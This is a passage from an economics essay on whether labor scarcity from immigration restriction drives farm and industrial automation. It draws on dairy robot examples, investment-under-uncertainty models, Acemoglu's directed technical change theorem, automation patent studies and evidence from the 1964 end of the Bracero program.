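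- If farmers can also change methods and crops, and some were already using each method, wages don't rise at all.

Only the last case involves automation, and in that case wages don't change. This complicates using rising pay as a test for scarcity, because pay can stay flat if employers respond to scarcity by switching to methods that need fewer workers. Data on machines and crops can help show whether employers have switched, and Clemens and colleagues used such data to test their model on the end of the Bracero program in 1964.

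The zero wage effect depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that all farms growing a crop in a region have the same break-even wage, so the slightest wage rise makes some of them switch, and that they switch immediately and at no cost. It allows regions to differ in soil and in the price of capital, but real farms also differ within a region, as the dairy example shows, so wages must rise a little to get each further group of farms to buy machines. The flat stretch still matters in practice. Clemens and colleagues point out that American and Japanese farmers used horses alongside tractors and power tillers for about 30 years.

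Average pay can also hide differences between workers. If the workers who leave are mostly field hands, the remaining foremen and drivers have fewer people to direct and less produce to haul. Clemens and colleagues show that the average pay of the remaining workers could then fall, even if pay for field hands rises.

### What delays the purchase

**Firm size.** A milking robot serves roughly 50 to 60 cows, so a farm with 70 cows would need two. That is as many as Cabrera's farm, which uses both fully, but the smaller farm would save less labor with them. If milking time is proportional to herd size, the smaller farm's break-even wage is about $33 an hour, more than twice that of Cabrera's farm. The same wage rise can therefore lead a medium-sized farm to automate and a small one to close. Hemminger told the farm news site Ag Proud that robots also don't suit the way big dairies work, because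 they manage cows in groups.

**Credit.** Raising the interest rate from 7.5% to 10% raises the break-even wage on Cabrera's farm from $14.77 to about $16.80. A bank may also refuse to lend. Steve Larson, a farm lender in Wisconsin, told The Packer's *Robot Economics* that barns with robots use up more of a farmer's equity, the part of the farm's value that isn't owed to lenders, and that farmers who take them on need strong finances. A farm that has just lost its workers and some of its income may struggle to get a loan.

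**Machines and technicians.** Appelbaum said on WNYC that there wouldn't be enough robots if every dairy tried to buy them at once. The manufacturer would probably raise prices or keep farmers waiting, and higher prices would raise the break-even wage. The dealer who supplied Hemminger's robots says a dairy needs 60 to 90 days after installation to reach peak performance. Robots also need repair technicians, who can be scarce too.

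**The value of waiting.** A farmer who keeps hiring can still buy robots next year, but buying them is hard to undo, since a used robot sells at a discount and a rebuilt barn can't be moved. Pindyck's (1990) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, it can expect a profit of $300 in today's money. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it can expect $386. Waiting costs the firm a year of sales, but it avoids building a factory that turns out to be worth less than $800.

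An immigration policy that the government may reverse puts employers in the same position. Suppose Cabrera's farm expects no extra milk, so its break-even wage is $23, and a crackdown has raised its labor cost to $24. Next year the crackdown is equally likely to intensify, raising the cost to $28 for good, or to end, returning it to $20. If the farmer buys now, the expected profit over ten years is about $26,000 in today's money, compared with about $61,000 if the farmer waits a year and buys only if the cost rises to $28. The farmer does better to wait, even though the usual rule favors buying and both the current wage and the expected future wage are above the break-even wage.

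Simulations by McDonald and Siegel in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* showed that, under plausible conditions, a firm should wait to invest until a project's benefits are twice its cost. For a dairy farmer who expects no extra milk from robots, that rule would raise the wage at which he should buy them from $23 to about $40.

Floridi and colleagues applied this theory to milking robots. They simulated Dutch farms that could buy robots in 2010–2013 or later, when they would know more about labor costs, milk prices and European farm subsidies. Labor was expected to cost about €15 an hour in the later period, give or take 20%. Given that uncertainty and no government aid, even the largest farm, with 213 cows, put off the purchase. When the government paid a quarter of the cost, the largest farm bought immediately, but the three smaller ones still waited. Uncertainty about milk prices delayed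 purchases even more than uncertainty about wages, so expecting labor to stay scarce would not have removed the farmers' main reason to wait.

Changes in immigration policy have given American farmers reasons to delay buying machines. In June 2025 the Trump administration paused immigration arrests on farms and resumed them within a week, as Ramer and Swinhart (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The Biden administration raised the minimum wage for seasonal guest workers, and the Trump administration cut it. The national rate for entry-level guest workers in 2026–27 is $12.31 an hour, according to Domel, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau. A grower who bought a harvesting machine because guest workers were becoming more expensive now competes with neighbors who kept hiring them and can now pay them less.

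Pindyck concluded that stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or lower interest rates. If so, a modest limit on immigration that employers expect to last could lead to more automation than a severe one they expect the next president to lift. But the value of waiting falls when delay is expensive. Cows need milking every day, so a dairy that can't find milkers at any reasonable wage may not be able to wait a year.

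### What the Hemminger farm can't prove

Restrictionists often cite Hemminger's dairy as proof that enforcement leads to automation, and Jenkins calls it a template. Hemminger's account partly supports them. In The Star's *Americans won't fill migrant jobs* (2026), a reprint of Appelbaum's column, he said the "main driver" was that after the arrest he didn't want both his vegetables and his dairy to depend on workers whose papers the authorities could challenge.

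Hemminger feared losing his workers suddenly, and a farmer can add that risk to the cost of labor. If a farm like Cabrera's had a one-in-ten chance each year of a raid that cost it $100,000 in lost milk and emergency hiring, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year, or about $2.60 for each hour of labor that robots would save. Enforcement can therefore lead farms to buy machines even if wages don't change.

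But Hemminger gave other reasons when Ag Proud interviewed him about two years after the purchase. His herd was growing from 500 cows to 700 and his old milking parlor was worn out, so he had to either build a new parlor or buy robots. This lowers the effective price of robots, because buying them saves the farmer the cost of a parlor. On Cabrera's farm, if a new parlor would have cost $200,000, the robots would cost only $250,000 more, and the break-even wage would be about $15.40 even with no extra milk. Hemminger had also spent five years visiting dairies with robots in Canada and Europe before he installed his first, so he was evidently considering them well before 2007. The arrest may have settled a decision he was already close to making.

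He also limited the risk. Pete Maslyn, the dairy's manager, told Lee, an editor at the trade magazine Progressive Dairyman, that the first four robots were "a little bit of an experiment." If they had failed, the farm would have removed them and added a parlor to the new barn. The dairy closed its old parlor two years later. By the time it had 17 robots, it needed 40% less labor despite adding 300 cows. Part of the later growth in milk per worker may come from better feeding and breeding, new barns and a herd that now has more than 2,000 cows.

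One farm also can't show what its owner would have done without the arrest, or how other farms respond to arrests. Drumgoon Dairy in South Dakota responded differently to losing workers, by hiring new ones. It had begun milking with robots in early 2021, as part of a 20-robot system. Pfankuch, a reporter for South Dakota News Watch, put the system's total cost at $12 million. According to AgWeb's *Overnight Exodus*, nobody took the jobs the farm advertised for technicians to maintain the robots, and the owners decided to remove the machines because running and servicing them cost so much. In spring 2025, a federal audit of workers' documents forced the farm to dismiss 38 of its 54 employees. Neighboring farms lent help, the owners recruited in the United States and abroad, and nine months later the dairy had a full but less experienced workforce.

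## When scarcity leads to the invention of new machines

The break-even wage applies to machines that manufacturers already sell. A new, cheaper design for a milking robot lowers that wage for every dairy, including those with plenty of workers. If labor scarcity leads engineers to develop such designs, it could affect automation far more than purchases by the farms that lost workers would suggest. Economists have argued for almost a century about whether scarcity leads to such inventions.

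### Hicks, Habakkuk and Allen

The British economist John Hicks gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when labor becomes expensive relative to capital, people buy more goods that take little labor to make, firms switch to known methods that were previously unprofitable, and inventors look for new methods. He called a change in relative prices "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that saves whatever has become expensive. Hicks thought this explained why so many inventions save labor. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so labor kept getting more expensive relative to machines.

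Hicks did not explain who would pay for the inventing, and economists who turned his idea into mathematics in the 1960s struggled with that gap. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the difficulty in *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014). The models assumed that each firm picks the technology that cuts its current costs fastest. Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus objected that a firm has no good reason to do that instead of maximizing its profits over time. But a model of profit-maximizing firms also failed. A firm can double its output by doubling its workers and machines, so if it also improves its technology, its output more than doubles, and every firm would gain by growing without limit.

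In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that labor scarcity made American industry mechanize faster than British industry in the 19th century. American workers were expensive and more were hard to find, so manufacturers had more to gain from machines. The economic historian Peter Temin objected in 1966 that interest rates were also higher in America, which made machines more expensive to own. Ferrie found that mechanization was fastest where unskilled workers suddenly arrived, which is also hard to reconcile with Habakkuk's account.

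Robert Allen, another economic historian, has argued that high wages were the main cause of Britain's Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu (2010) summarizes the argument in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine all cut the labor needed to make cotton goods. These British inventions spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant smaller savings. But the jenny replaced hand spinners, most of them women and children. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of spinners' earnings and found that their pay was low and had not risen much before the jenny appeared. Cheap labor may still explain why the machines spread slowly in India, but that doesn't show that high wages led to their invention in Britain.

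### Dearer labor and a smaller market

Directed technical change is the theory that supplies and prices of labor, capital and land influence which technologies people invent and adopt. Since the late 1990s, its models have avoided the problem that troubled the 1960s literature by having a separate company do the inventing. The company pays once to develop a design, has a monopoly on it and sells machines to many competing firms. Its profit therefore depends on both how much a machine is worth to each customer and how many customers there are, and labor scarcity can raise one while lowering the other.

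In a hypothetical region, growers farm 10,000 acres of a fruit that needs one picker for every two acres, and each picker earns $30,000 a season. A toolmaker could develop a platform that lets each picker harvest 10% more, or a harvester that replaces pickers altogether. Then 1,000 of the 5,000 pickers have to leave, and pay rises to $33,000.

The platform is now worth $3,300 per picker instead of $3,000, but there are fewer pickers to use it, so its market shrinks from $15 million to $13.2 million a season. The harvester saves $16,500 an acre instead of $15,000. If growers still want to farm all their land, the harvester's market grows from $150 million to $165 million. If they give up the 2,000 acres they can't staff, perhaps because imports undercut them, it shrinks to $132 million. When growers farm less land, inventors can therefore have less incentive to develop even a machine that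 replaces workers.

In *Directed technical change*, Acemoglu (2002) analyzed two forces. A price effect encourages inventions for use with scarce inputs, and a market-size effect encourages inventions for use with abundant ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily firms can substitute one input for another.

### Acemoglu's theorem

The 2010 paper states a general condition. Suppose output depends on a function G(L, Z, θ), where L is labor, Z stands for other inputs such as land and capital, and θ is the level of technology. A company pays C(θ) to develop technology of level θ. In Acemoglu's main version, its income from selling machines, after the cost of making them, equals G, so it chooses θ to maximize

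G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ).

It keeps improving the technology until the next improvement would add no more to G than it costs. Acemoglu then considers a fall in L with Z unchanged. The effect depends on the marginal product of labor, the output that one more worker adds.

- If better technology lowers the marginal product of labor, the technology is strongly labor-saving, and scarcity raises θ.
- If better technology raises the marginal product of labor, the technology is strongly labor-complementary, and scarcity lowers θ.

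The reason is a mathematical symmetry. If a better harvester makes an extra picker less useful, then an extra picker makes a better harvester less useful to the same degree, because both effects equal ∂²G/∂L∂θ. When pickers leave, a better harvester therefore becomes more valuable, while a better platform becomes less valuable because it needs pickers to stand on it.

A numerical example shows both outcomes. Let the development cost be θ²/2, leave out the other inputs, and let labor fall from 1 to 0.8.

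If G = √(L + θ), workers and technology can replace each other. A small improvement adds 1/(2√(L + θ)) to G and costs θ. Setting the two equal gives 4θ²(L + θ) = 1. When labor falls from 1 to 0.8, θ rises 6.7%, from 0.420 to 0.448.

If G = √(Lθ), technology θ is useless without workers L. A small improvement in technology adds ½√(L/θ) per unit, which equals the marginal cost θ when θ³ = L/4. When L falls from 1 to 0.8, technology therefore falls from 0.630 to 0.585, or by 7.2%.

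| Effect of 20% less labor | G = √(L + θ) | G = √(Lθ) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in technology θ | +6.7% | −7.2% |
| Change in G if θ had stayed the same | −7.3% | −10.6% |
| Change in G with the new θ | −6.3% | −13.8% |
| Change in wage if θ had stayed the same | +7.9% | +11.8% |
| Change in wage with the new θ | +6.7% | +7.7% |

In the labor-saving case, faster invention makes up for only about a seventh of the lost output. In the other case, slower invention adds to the loss. Acemoglu shows that total output can rise when labor becomes scarce, but only if the technology is strongly labor-saving and the firms that use it gain much more from each improvement than the inventor does.

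The theorem also applies to individual industries. When immigration restriction raises wages across an economy, it can speed up invention in industries where machines replace workers and slow it in industries where machines help them.

### When new machines add to output

If firms merely choose among known techniques, pay the full cost and keep the full benefit, scarcity cannot lead them to adopt one that raises net output, meaning output minus the cost of the technology. They already use the techniques that give the highest net output with the workers they have. When workers leave, another technique may become the best, but it would have lowered net output before they left. Popular accounts nonetheless treat any machine that replaces missing workers as progress.

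In the hypothetical valley described earlier, machines broke even at a wage of $10,000 a season, and using them at $9,000 would have wasted $80 an acre. Growers who switch when the wage rises are limiting their losses, and the valley gains no method that wasn't already available. Acemoglu makes the same point about Habakkuk's manufacturers. If they were choosing among techniques available to everyone, their machines would not have raised net output in Britain, since British firms would otherwise have adopted them too.

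Caplan's comparison with the broken window is right in this case, but it fails when whoever improves a technology doesn't collect the whole gain. This can happen when each firm's improvements add to knowledge that other firms use for free. It can also happen when a separate company sells the technology. In Acemoglu's model, for every extra dollar that a better design earns its seller before development costs, the workers and other owners of inputs at the firms using it gain at least another dollar. The seller ignores their gain and stops improving the design too early. If labor scarcity leads the seller to improve the design further, net output is higher than it would have been with the same smaller workforce and the old technology.

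Hicks similarly distinguished two kinds of induced invention. The first kind would not have been profitable at the old prices and merely helps firms adjust. The second would have been profitable all along if anyone had known of it. *The Theory of Wages* describes the second kind as probably not very common and the only kind that really threatens workers' real incomes.

### When technology turns against workers

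A change in θ can also lower the wage that a workforce of a given size earns, even when the change is not an advance in technology. In both columns of the table, scarcity raises the wage by less once the inventor has responded to it. In the labor-saving case, better machines take over some of the work. In the complementary case, the remaining workers have worse machines than they would otherwise have.

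Acemoglu shows that, in general, when labor becomes scarce, technology shifts against labor whether it advances or falls back. So if factories rely less on workers after an immigration restriction, that alone doesn't show that engineers have invented more.

The result also weakens the case that restriction raises pay, because scarcity can lower wages if the inventor responds strongly enough. In one of Acemoglu's examples, the wage ends up equal to the cube root of employment, so halving employment cuts pay by about 21%. He offers this as a theoretical possibility, not an estimate for any real economy.

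### Why the choice of model matters

Most standard growth models imply that scarcity slows invention. In the most common, the Cobb-Douglas form, output is H(Z, θ) × Lᵝ, where L is labor and β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Any improvement that doubles H also doubles what an extra worker adds to output, so technology in this form is always strongly labor-complementary.

Other standard forms allow labor-saving technology only in special cases. One of them treats better technology as if it gave firms more capital. In that form, technology is labor-saving only if workers and capital are easy to substitute for each other, and land or another fixed input earns a large share of income. By the estimates that Clemens and colleagues used for postwar US farming, the fixed input would have to earn more than 62% of farm income, but land and materials together earned 7%.

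In another form, better technology acts like extra workers. This can save labor if firms can't easily use more labor without more capital. Suppose a factory has ten presses, each with an operator, and a new control system lets one person run two presses. The factory then needs only five operators, and a sixth would add no output. But if workers earn 60% of income, this form saves labor only when a 1% rise in the price of labor relative to capital cuts the use of labor relative to capital by less than 0.4%.

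Task-based models instead treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either a worker or a machine can do, as the economist Joseph Zeira did in 1998. Suppose machines in a shirt factory can cut cloth at a quarter of a worker's cost, pack for slightly less than a worker, fold for slightly more and sew for five times as much. The factory automates cutting and packing. If wages rise by 10%, it may automate folding too, but sewing remains manual.

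In these models, θ separates the tasks done by machines from those done by workers. When θ rises, the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks, so an extra worker adds less output, which is why automation in these models tends to be strongly labor-saving. Automation's response to labor scarcity can still be modest. In a simplified example of Acemoglu's, employment falls by almost half, and θ rises only from 0.75 to 0.80.

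This tendency doesn't always hold, because cheaper machine work also raises total output, and with it the demand for tasks that people still do. In the version with a seller of technology, Acemoglu finds that automation is certain to be labor-saving only under further conditions, for example if the economy also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land. In a 2018 model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones for people, and higher wages encourage automation at the expense of new tasks.

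Acemoglu concedes that two centuries of rising wages make labor-complementary technology look more plausible, but he shows that they are also compatible with labor-saving technology. In his growth model, each step of automation lowers the marginal product of labor at the time, but it also adds to knowledge that makes all production more efficient later. Wages fall slightly behind in the short run and grow faster in the long run. Whether scarcity leads to more invention depends on which model fits, so only data can settle the question.

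### Evidence from automation patents

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether machine makers invent more automation technology when their customers' workers become more expensive.

The researchers first had to separate automation patents from other machinery patents. Patent offices sort inventions into detailed technical categories. For each machinery category, the researchers calculated the share of English-language European patents containing terms such as "robot", "numerical control" or "labor". They counted the 5% of categories with the highest shares as automation. In each of these, at least 48% of the patents used such terms. As a check, they looked at US industries from 1980 to 1998 and found that routine work declined more in industries whose machinery relied more on automation patents.

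The 3,236 firms in the sample filed 53.5% of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions for which a firm sought protection in at least two countries. Hémous and colleagues did not know who the firms' customers were, so they estimated each firm's markets from the countries where it had patented machinery before 1995, giving larger economies more weight. They then averaged manufacturing wages across those countries. This is a shift-share design like the one for migrant inflows, with changes in national wages as the shift and each firm's earlier patents as the share.

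Two German machine makers, for example, might face different wages because one sells mostly in Italy and the other in the United States. The strictest versions of the test compare firms from the same country in the same year, which removes anything that affects all German inventors alike. The researchers also controlled for the wages of college graduates and for existing knowledge of automation in each firm and its surroundings.

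When the wages that customers paid low-skill workers (those without a high school diploma) rose by 1%, firms filed 2% to 5% more automation patents about two years later. The same firms' other machinery patents barely responded, so the result doesn't reflect a general increase in inventing. The researchers reassigned the countries' wage histories at random 4,000 times, and this seldom produced effects as large as the real ones.

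Wages can rise because customers' businesses are booming, and a boom could lead to automation patents for reasons other than wages. Hémous and colleagues argue that the wage changes left after their controls come mostly from labor supply and regulation. They also tested two policies directly. One was the minimum wage. Increases had a similar effect across 22 countries, although the effect was weaker when they used only foreign minimum wages.

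The other policy was Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which cut long-term unemployment benefits, loosened the rules on temporary work and reduced social contributions on low-paid jobs. Economists generally credit the reforms with increasing the supply of labor, the opposite of what immigration restriction does. Non-German firms that sold more in Germany had been raising their automation patents faster than firms that sold less there, and after 2005 that trend reversed. By 2010, a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany had increased its automation patents by about 27% less than a firm with no German market.

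That effect is suspiciously large. After the reforms, the ratio of low-skill to high-skill pay in Germany fell by about 12% relative to the rest of the world. For a firm with a tenth of its market there, this is a change of about 1.2%, which would reduce automation patents by about 3% at the study's estimate. The researchers consider the two results consistent, but the figure they compare with the 27%, a drop of about 31%, applies to a firm that sells only in Germany. Something other than wages may have turned these firms away from automation, or the estimate may be imprecise. The gap also began to close after 2010.

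### What the patent study implies for immigration policy

The study measures the effect of wages, not immigration, so it supports the claim that restriction speeds up automation only if restriction raises pay. It also implies that the effect depends on which immigrants a country turns away. When college graduates' wages rose by 1%, automation patents fell by about as much as they rose when low-skill wages rose by 1%. Engineers and technicians program and maintain machines, so higher pay for them makes automation more expensive. A restriction that raised both groups' pay equally would therefore have little effect on automation patents. Since 2025, US restrictions have cut both H-1B visas for specialists and low-paid migration.

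One country's policy also has a limited effect on inventors who sell in many countries. The United States made up 21% of the average firm's market in the sample. If restriction raised US low-skill manufacturing wages by 5% and wages elsewhere didn't change, the average firm's customers would pay roughly 1% more for low-skill labor, and the firm would file 2% to 5% more automation patents. Firms that sell mainly in the United States would respond more.

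Inventions can build on each other, while adoption stops once every firm has the machine. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10% cut in the gap between high-skill and low-skill pay across all countries from 1995 to 2009, and the share of automation in machinery patents rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points. More than half of that increase came from firms learning from other inventors nearby rather than responding directly to wages. The simulation left out the effect that new machines would have had on wages.

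A patent count doesn't measure how many firms bought the machine or how many workers it replaced. The sample includes only companies that had already patented in more than one country, so it cannot show whether scarcity leads newcomers to start inventing.

Two other studies measure invention after changes in migration itself. Patents for labor-intensive crops rose relative to patents for other crops after the Bracero program ended. German regions that received more migrants produced fewer automation patents. The 2026 study of birth rates that Cass cited also counts labor-saving patents, but its evidence comes from aging, not border policy.

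None of this research tests whether scarcity speeds up the invention of AI software. The patents in Hémous and colleagues' study cover machinery and end in 2011. The researchers suggest applying their method to AI, which automates work that college graduates do, to learn how rising high-skill wages affect its development (University of Zurich, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, 2025). Rising high-skill wages reduced automation in machinery because graduates ran the machines, but they could have the opposite effect on software that does graduates' own work.

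## The end of the Bracero program in 1964

The Bracero program brought Mexican guest workers to American farms between 1942 and 1964. When the US government ended it, farmers in some states lost about a third of their seasonal workers, while farmers in many other states lost none. Economists can therefore compare the two groups of states to see how a deliberate cut in immigration affected wages, machines and inventions.

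### How the program worked and how it closed

The United States and Mexico signed the first Bracero agreement in August 1942 to supply wartime labor. Early braceros also worked on railroads, in mines and on building sites, but after the war nearly all worked on farms. Contracts typically ran from six weeks to six months, and employers paid wages and covered housing and transport. At the program's peak in the mid-1950s, almost half a million workers came each year.

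Opponents said that braceros took jobs from American farm workers and held down their pay. President John F. Kennedy agreed, relying on the findings of a commission that the labor secretary had appointed in 1959. According to Clemens and colleagues, the commission collected anecdotes about employers who paid braceros less than the required wage, but it didn't use the farm wage data that the Agriculture Department had gathered for years.

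In March 1962 the Kennedy administration began requiring farmers to offer braceros at least the statewide average farm wage. In some areas this was considerably more than the local wage (San 2021, *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*). The program ended on December 31, 1964, under President Lyndon Johnson.

The end of the Bracero program was closer to a pure cut in labor supply than the US restrictions of 2025. Braceros usually lived in isolated work camps and spent little of their pay in the United States, so businesses lost few customers when they left. Other foreign workers did not replace them either. Clemens and colleagues found that the number of Jamaican, Bahamian and other non-Mexican guest workers barely rose after 1964.

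The evidence suggests that few unauthorized workers replaced the braceros at first. Mexican records show that 179,298 braceros left for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 returned. Arrests at the border barely rose over the next several years, although the Border Patrol had slightly more staff. Illegal migration from Mexico increased sharply only in the early 1970s, so farmers went without most of the missing workers for at least five years.

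### Wages and jobs after the braceros left

Clemens and colleagues were the first to compile the government's state-by-state counts of seasonal farm workers, which they collected from archives. They measured each state's dependence on the Bracero program by the Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. Six states, including California, Texas and Arizona, relied on braceros for more than 20% of these workers. Another 17 had some braceros, and 23 had none.

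They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare how wages and employment changed in these states. After inflation, farm wages rose at similar rates in the six most dependent states and the 17 less dependent ones, and faster in states that had never had braceros. Varden Fuller, an economist writing at the time, was surprised that California's farm wages rose at nearly the national rate in 1965 and 1966.

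The main estimate implies that ending the program lowered hourly farm pay by about 2.5% in a state where braceros had been 30% of seasonal workers. The margin of error runs from about a 6% fall to about a 1.4% rise. That range rules out the 12% rise that the model of Clemens and colleagues predicts if farmers change nothing, and the 3% rise it predicts if they change only how much equipment they use.

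The evidence against the 3% prediction is weaker than it looks, because the prediction assumes that the state lost 30% of its farm labor. Braceros were 30% of its *seasonal* workers, but the survey covered pay for hired labor in general. If seasonal workers did half of all hired work, the state lost only 15% of its hired labor, and the predicted rise would be about 1.5%, which is barely outside the margin of error. The 12% prediction would fall to 6%, which is still well outside the margin of error.

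The number of American seasonal workers did not measurably rise in the states that lost braceros, but this estimate is much less precise than the one for wages. For a state where braceros had been 30% of seasonal workers, the estimate is consistent with anything from a 32% fall in American workers to a 23% rise. If the other 70% were Americans, a 23% rise would add about 16 workers for every 30 braceros lost, replacing about half of them.

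Other evidence makes replacement on that scale unlikely. Two years after the program ended, Department of Agriculture researchers wrote that neither growers nor the state employment service had been able to recruit enough workers to replace the braceros. Clemens and colleagues also used a broader count of hired farm workers, which includes unauthorized migrants. Their results for the 35 states with such data were consistent with farms replacing none of the braceros, but were only suggestive.

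Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz, who had campaigned against the program, said that its end had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. He cited a rise in the number of American seasonal workers in California, Michigan and Texas between 1964 and 1965. But a similar temporary increase occurred in states that had never had braceros, so something other than the program's end probably caused at least part of the rise.

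Comparing states could miss a rise in wages that happened in all of them. Farmers in Vermont, for example, might have kept pay low before 1964 by threatening to bring in braceros. In that case, wages there would have risen along with California's when the program ended. Clemens and colleagues reply that the threat would have been most credible in states that already had a few braceros, yet their results stayed the same when they left out the states with none. They also found no sign that American workers moved between states in large numbers.

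Crop prices could also have spread the effect to states without braceros. If California grew less lettuce, prices might have risen, and growers elsewhere might have planted more and hired more workers. That would have raised wages in those states and hidden a rise in California. The model rules this out by assuming a fixed world price, which is more realistic for cotton than for fresh vegetables.

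Even if wages didn't rise, farmers may have produced less instead of automating, because in the model either response can keep wages from rising. The evidence on individual crops shows which response they chose.

### What farmers did with each crop

Clemens and colleagues tracked output in each state as a percentage of its 1964 level and compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with those that hadn't. They found that output fell most where growers had no machine available.

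| Crop | Machines available in 1964 | Output in states that relied on braceros, compared with other states |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Harvester available since the late 1950s but little used | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | Machines already harvested 78% of the crop | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | Machines did nearly all the harvesting; about 40% of farms also thinned and weeded by machine | Larger, longer fall |
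| Asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall |

Tomatoes are the clearest case of automation. Tomato picking in California employed more braceros than any other activity. The mechanical harvester roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers used it in its first years. Its use in California rose sharply immediately after the program ended. There was no comparable rise in Ohio, which had a few dozen braceros in 1956 and 1957 and none in other years.

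A machine that doubles output per worker has to be widely used to make up for a large loss of labor. If a county loses a third of its pickers, growers need to harvest two thirds of the crop by machine to keep output the same. The machines also couldn't handle the delicate tomatoes grown for the fresh market, about a fifth of production.

The comparison between California and Ohio is some evidence that the harvester was not about to spread everywhere anyway. But two states are a small sample, and they differ in climate and farm size, which could affect how well a large harvester works. The timing is still hard to explain without the end of the program, since growers had already been able to buy the machine for several years.

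The tomato harvester existed before 1964, so its rapid spread afterward is evidence that labor scarcity leads to adoption, not invention. The machine may also have helped to end the program, since growers who expected to harvest mechanically might have stopped lobbying for braceros. Clemens and colleagues tested this with congressional voting records. Support for the program dropped sharply in 1963, but only among representatives of states that didn't rely on it. Those from the most dependent states supported it to the end.

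Cotton harvesting was largely mechanized while cheap foreign labor was plentiful, though that labor may have slowed the change. Mechanical picking had been technically possible since the 1920s, but it became practical only after the development of more suitable plants, chemical weedkillers and gins that could handle machine-picked cotton. Machines harvested 8% of the crop in 1950 and 78% in 1964, and in most of those years several hundred thousand braceros came to US farms.

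In the longer version of their study, Clemens and colleagues found that cotton mechanization increased more in states that had depended on braceros. They also cite research on the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas, where cotton farmers all adopted mechanical harvesters after the Labor Department restricted the use of braceros. But by 1964 only about a fifth of the national crop was still harvested by hand.

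Sugar beet growers had used machines for the harvest since the early 1950s, but they still hired many workers in spring to thin the young plants and remove weeds. Machines for thinning and weeding had existed for two decades, but they worked poorly on plants that grew in clumps, and growers adopted them slowly until better seed became available. In 1964 the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists said that work on full mechanization "must be pushed with all speed" because the Bracero program was about to end.

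His appeal suggests that the expected shortage influenced the industry's research, but it doesn't show how much the shortage sped up that research. The data on mechanical thinning and weeding cover only one year after the program ended. Beet output in the affected states fell for longer than tomato or cotton output, as one would expect if many growers couldn't switch to machines quickly.

Farmers mostly responded by producing less of five of the nine crops that Clemens and colleagues examined. Asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers all had large and lasting falls in output in the affected states. Lettuce growers, for instance, saved some labor by cutting their fields less selectively and using more machinery to pack the heads into boxes, but not enough to make up for the missing workers. Citrus growers also lacked a harvester, but the relative fall in their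 output began earlier, after 1962.

These figures measure differences between states, not the national harvest. If California's lettuce output fell by 10% while that of states without braceros rose by 10%, the comparison would show a fall of 20 percentage points even if the nation grew nearly as much lettuce as before. Part of the lasting fall may therefore be production that moved to other states. Whether production moved or was lost hardly matters to a farm worker in California, but it does matter for the country's food supply.

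The pattern across crops fits the model well. Where a machine was available, farmers adopted it and output soon recovered, while growers without one produced less. But the study has complete mechanization data for very few crops and states. California alone grew nearly every crop on the list, so state averages can't show whether a particular farm bought a harvester, switched to another crop or closed.

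### Patents for harvesting machines

The harvester's quick spread doesn't show whether the shortage also led engineers to invent machines. Shmuel San, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested this by counting US patents for each crop before and after 1964. Comparing crops works better here than comparing states, because a harvester designed for California tomatoes can also be used in other states.

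San wrote a program that searched the text of patents on harvesting and mowing for the names of 16 crops and assigned each patent to the crop it mentioned first. About 2,500 patents from 1948 to 1985 matched. San dated each patent by when its application was filed, which is closer to the time of invention than the approval date. Four other ways of assigning patents, such as by the crop mentioned most often, gave similar results.

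For each crop, San calculated the share of seasonal labor hours worked by foreigners in 1964. Nearly all of these workers were Mexican, and their share ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. San then used a difference-in-differences design to test whether patents rose more for crops with a larger foreign share.

After 1964, each additional percentage point of foreign labor in a crop's workforce went with about 3.3% more patents a year. Crops typically differed by 16 percentage points, which corresponds to about 70% more patents, or nearly three more a year for a crop that had averaged four. When San gave more weight to patents that later inventors often cited, the effect was smaller, about 2.3% per percentage point.

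The increase started immediately, peaked three to four years after the program ended and lasted at least until 1985, when the data end. Before 1965, patents for the more exposed crops hadn't been growing faster than patents for other crops. San infers from the quick start that some designs were nearly ready, and that the expected shortage prompted their inventors to finish them or file for a patent. The long duration suggests that inventors also developed new machines.

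San checked whether inventors were about to make progress on the crops that used many braceros anyway. In one test, San predicted each crop's dependence on braceros from how close its growing areas were to Mexico and how many people of Mexican origin lived there in 1940. In another, San controlled for the dependence of technically similar crops, identified from patents that mention the crops together. The estimates ranged from 3.0% to 4.9% more patents for each percentage point of dependence on braceros.

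### How much a few crops affect the result

San's counts for individual crops show that the size of the effect depends heavily on cotton and potatoes. The table groups the 16 crops as San does and gives annual averages instead of totals, because the first period is 17 years long and the second is 21.

| Foreign share of seasonal work, 1964 | Patents a year, 1948–1964 | Patents a year, 1965–1985 | Change |
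|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4% (apples, beans, cotton, grapes, potatoes, tobacco) | 51.5 | 38.2 | −26% |
| Under 4%, without cotton and potatoes | 14.3 | 21.5 | +50% |
| 14–26% (asparagus, citrus, strawberries, sugar beets, tomatoes) | 9.1 | 17.7 | +94% |
| 27–55% (celery, cucumbers, lettuce, melons, sugarcane) | 4.2 | 8.8 | +108% |

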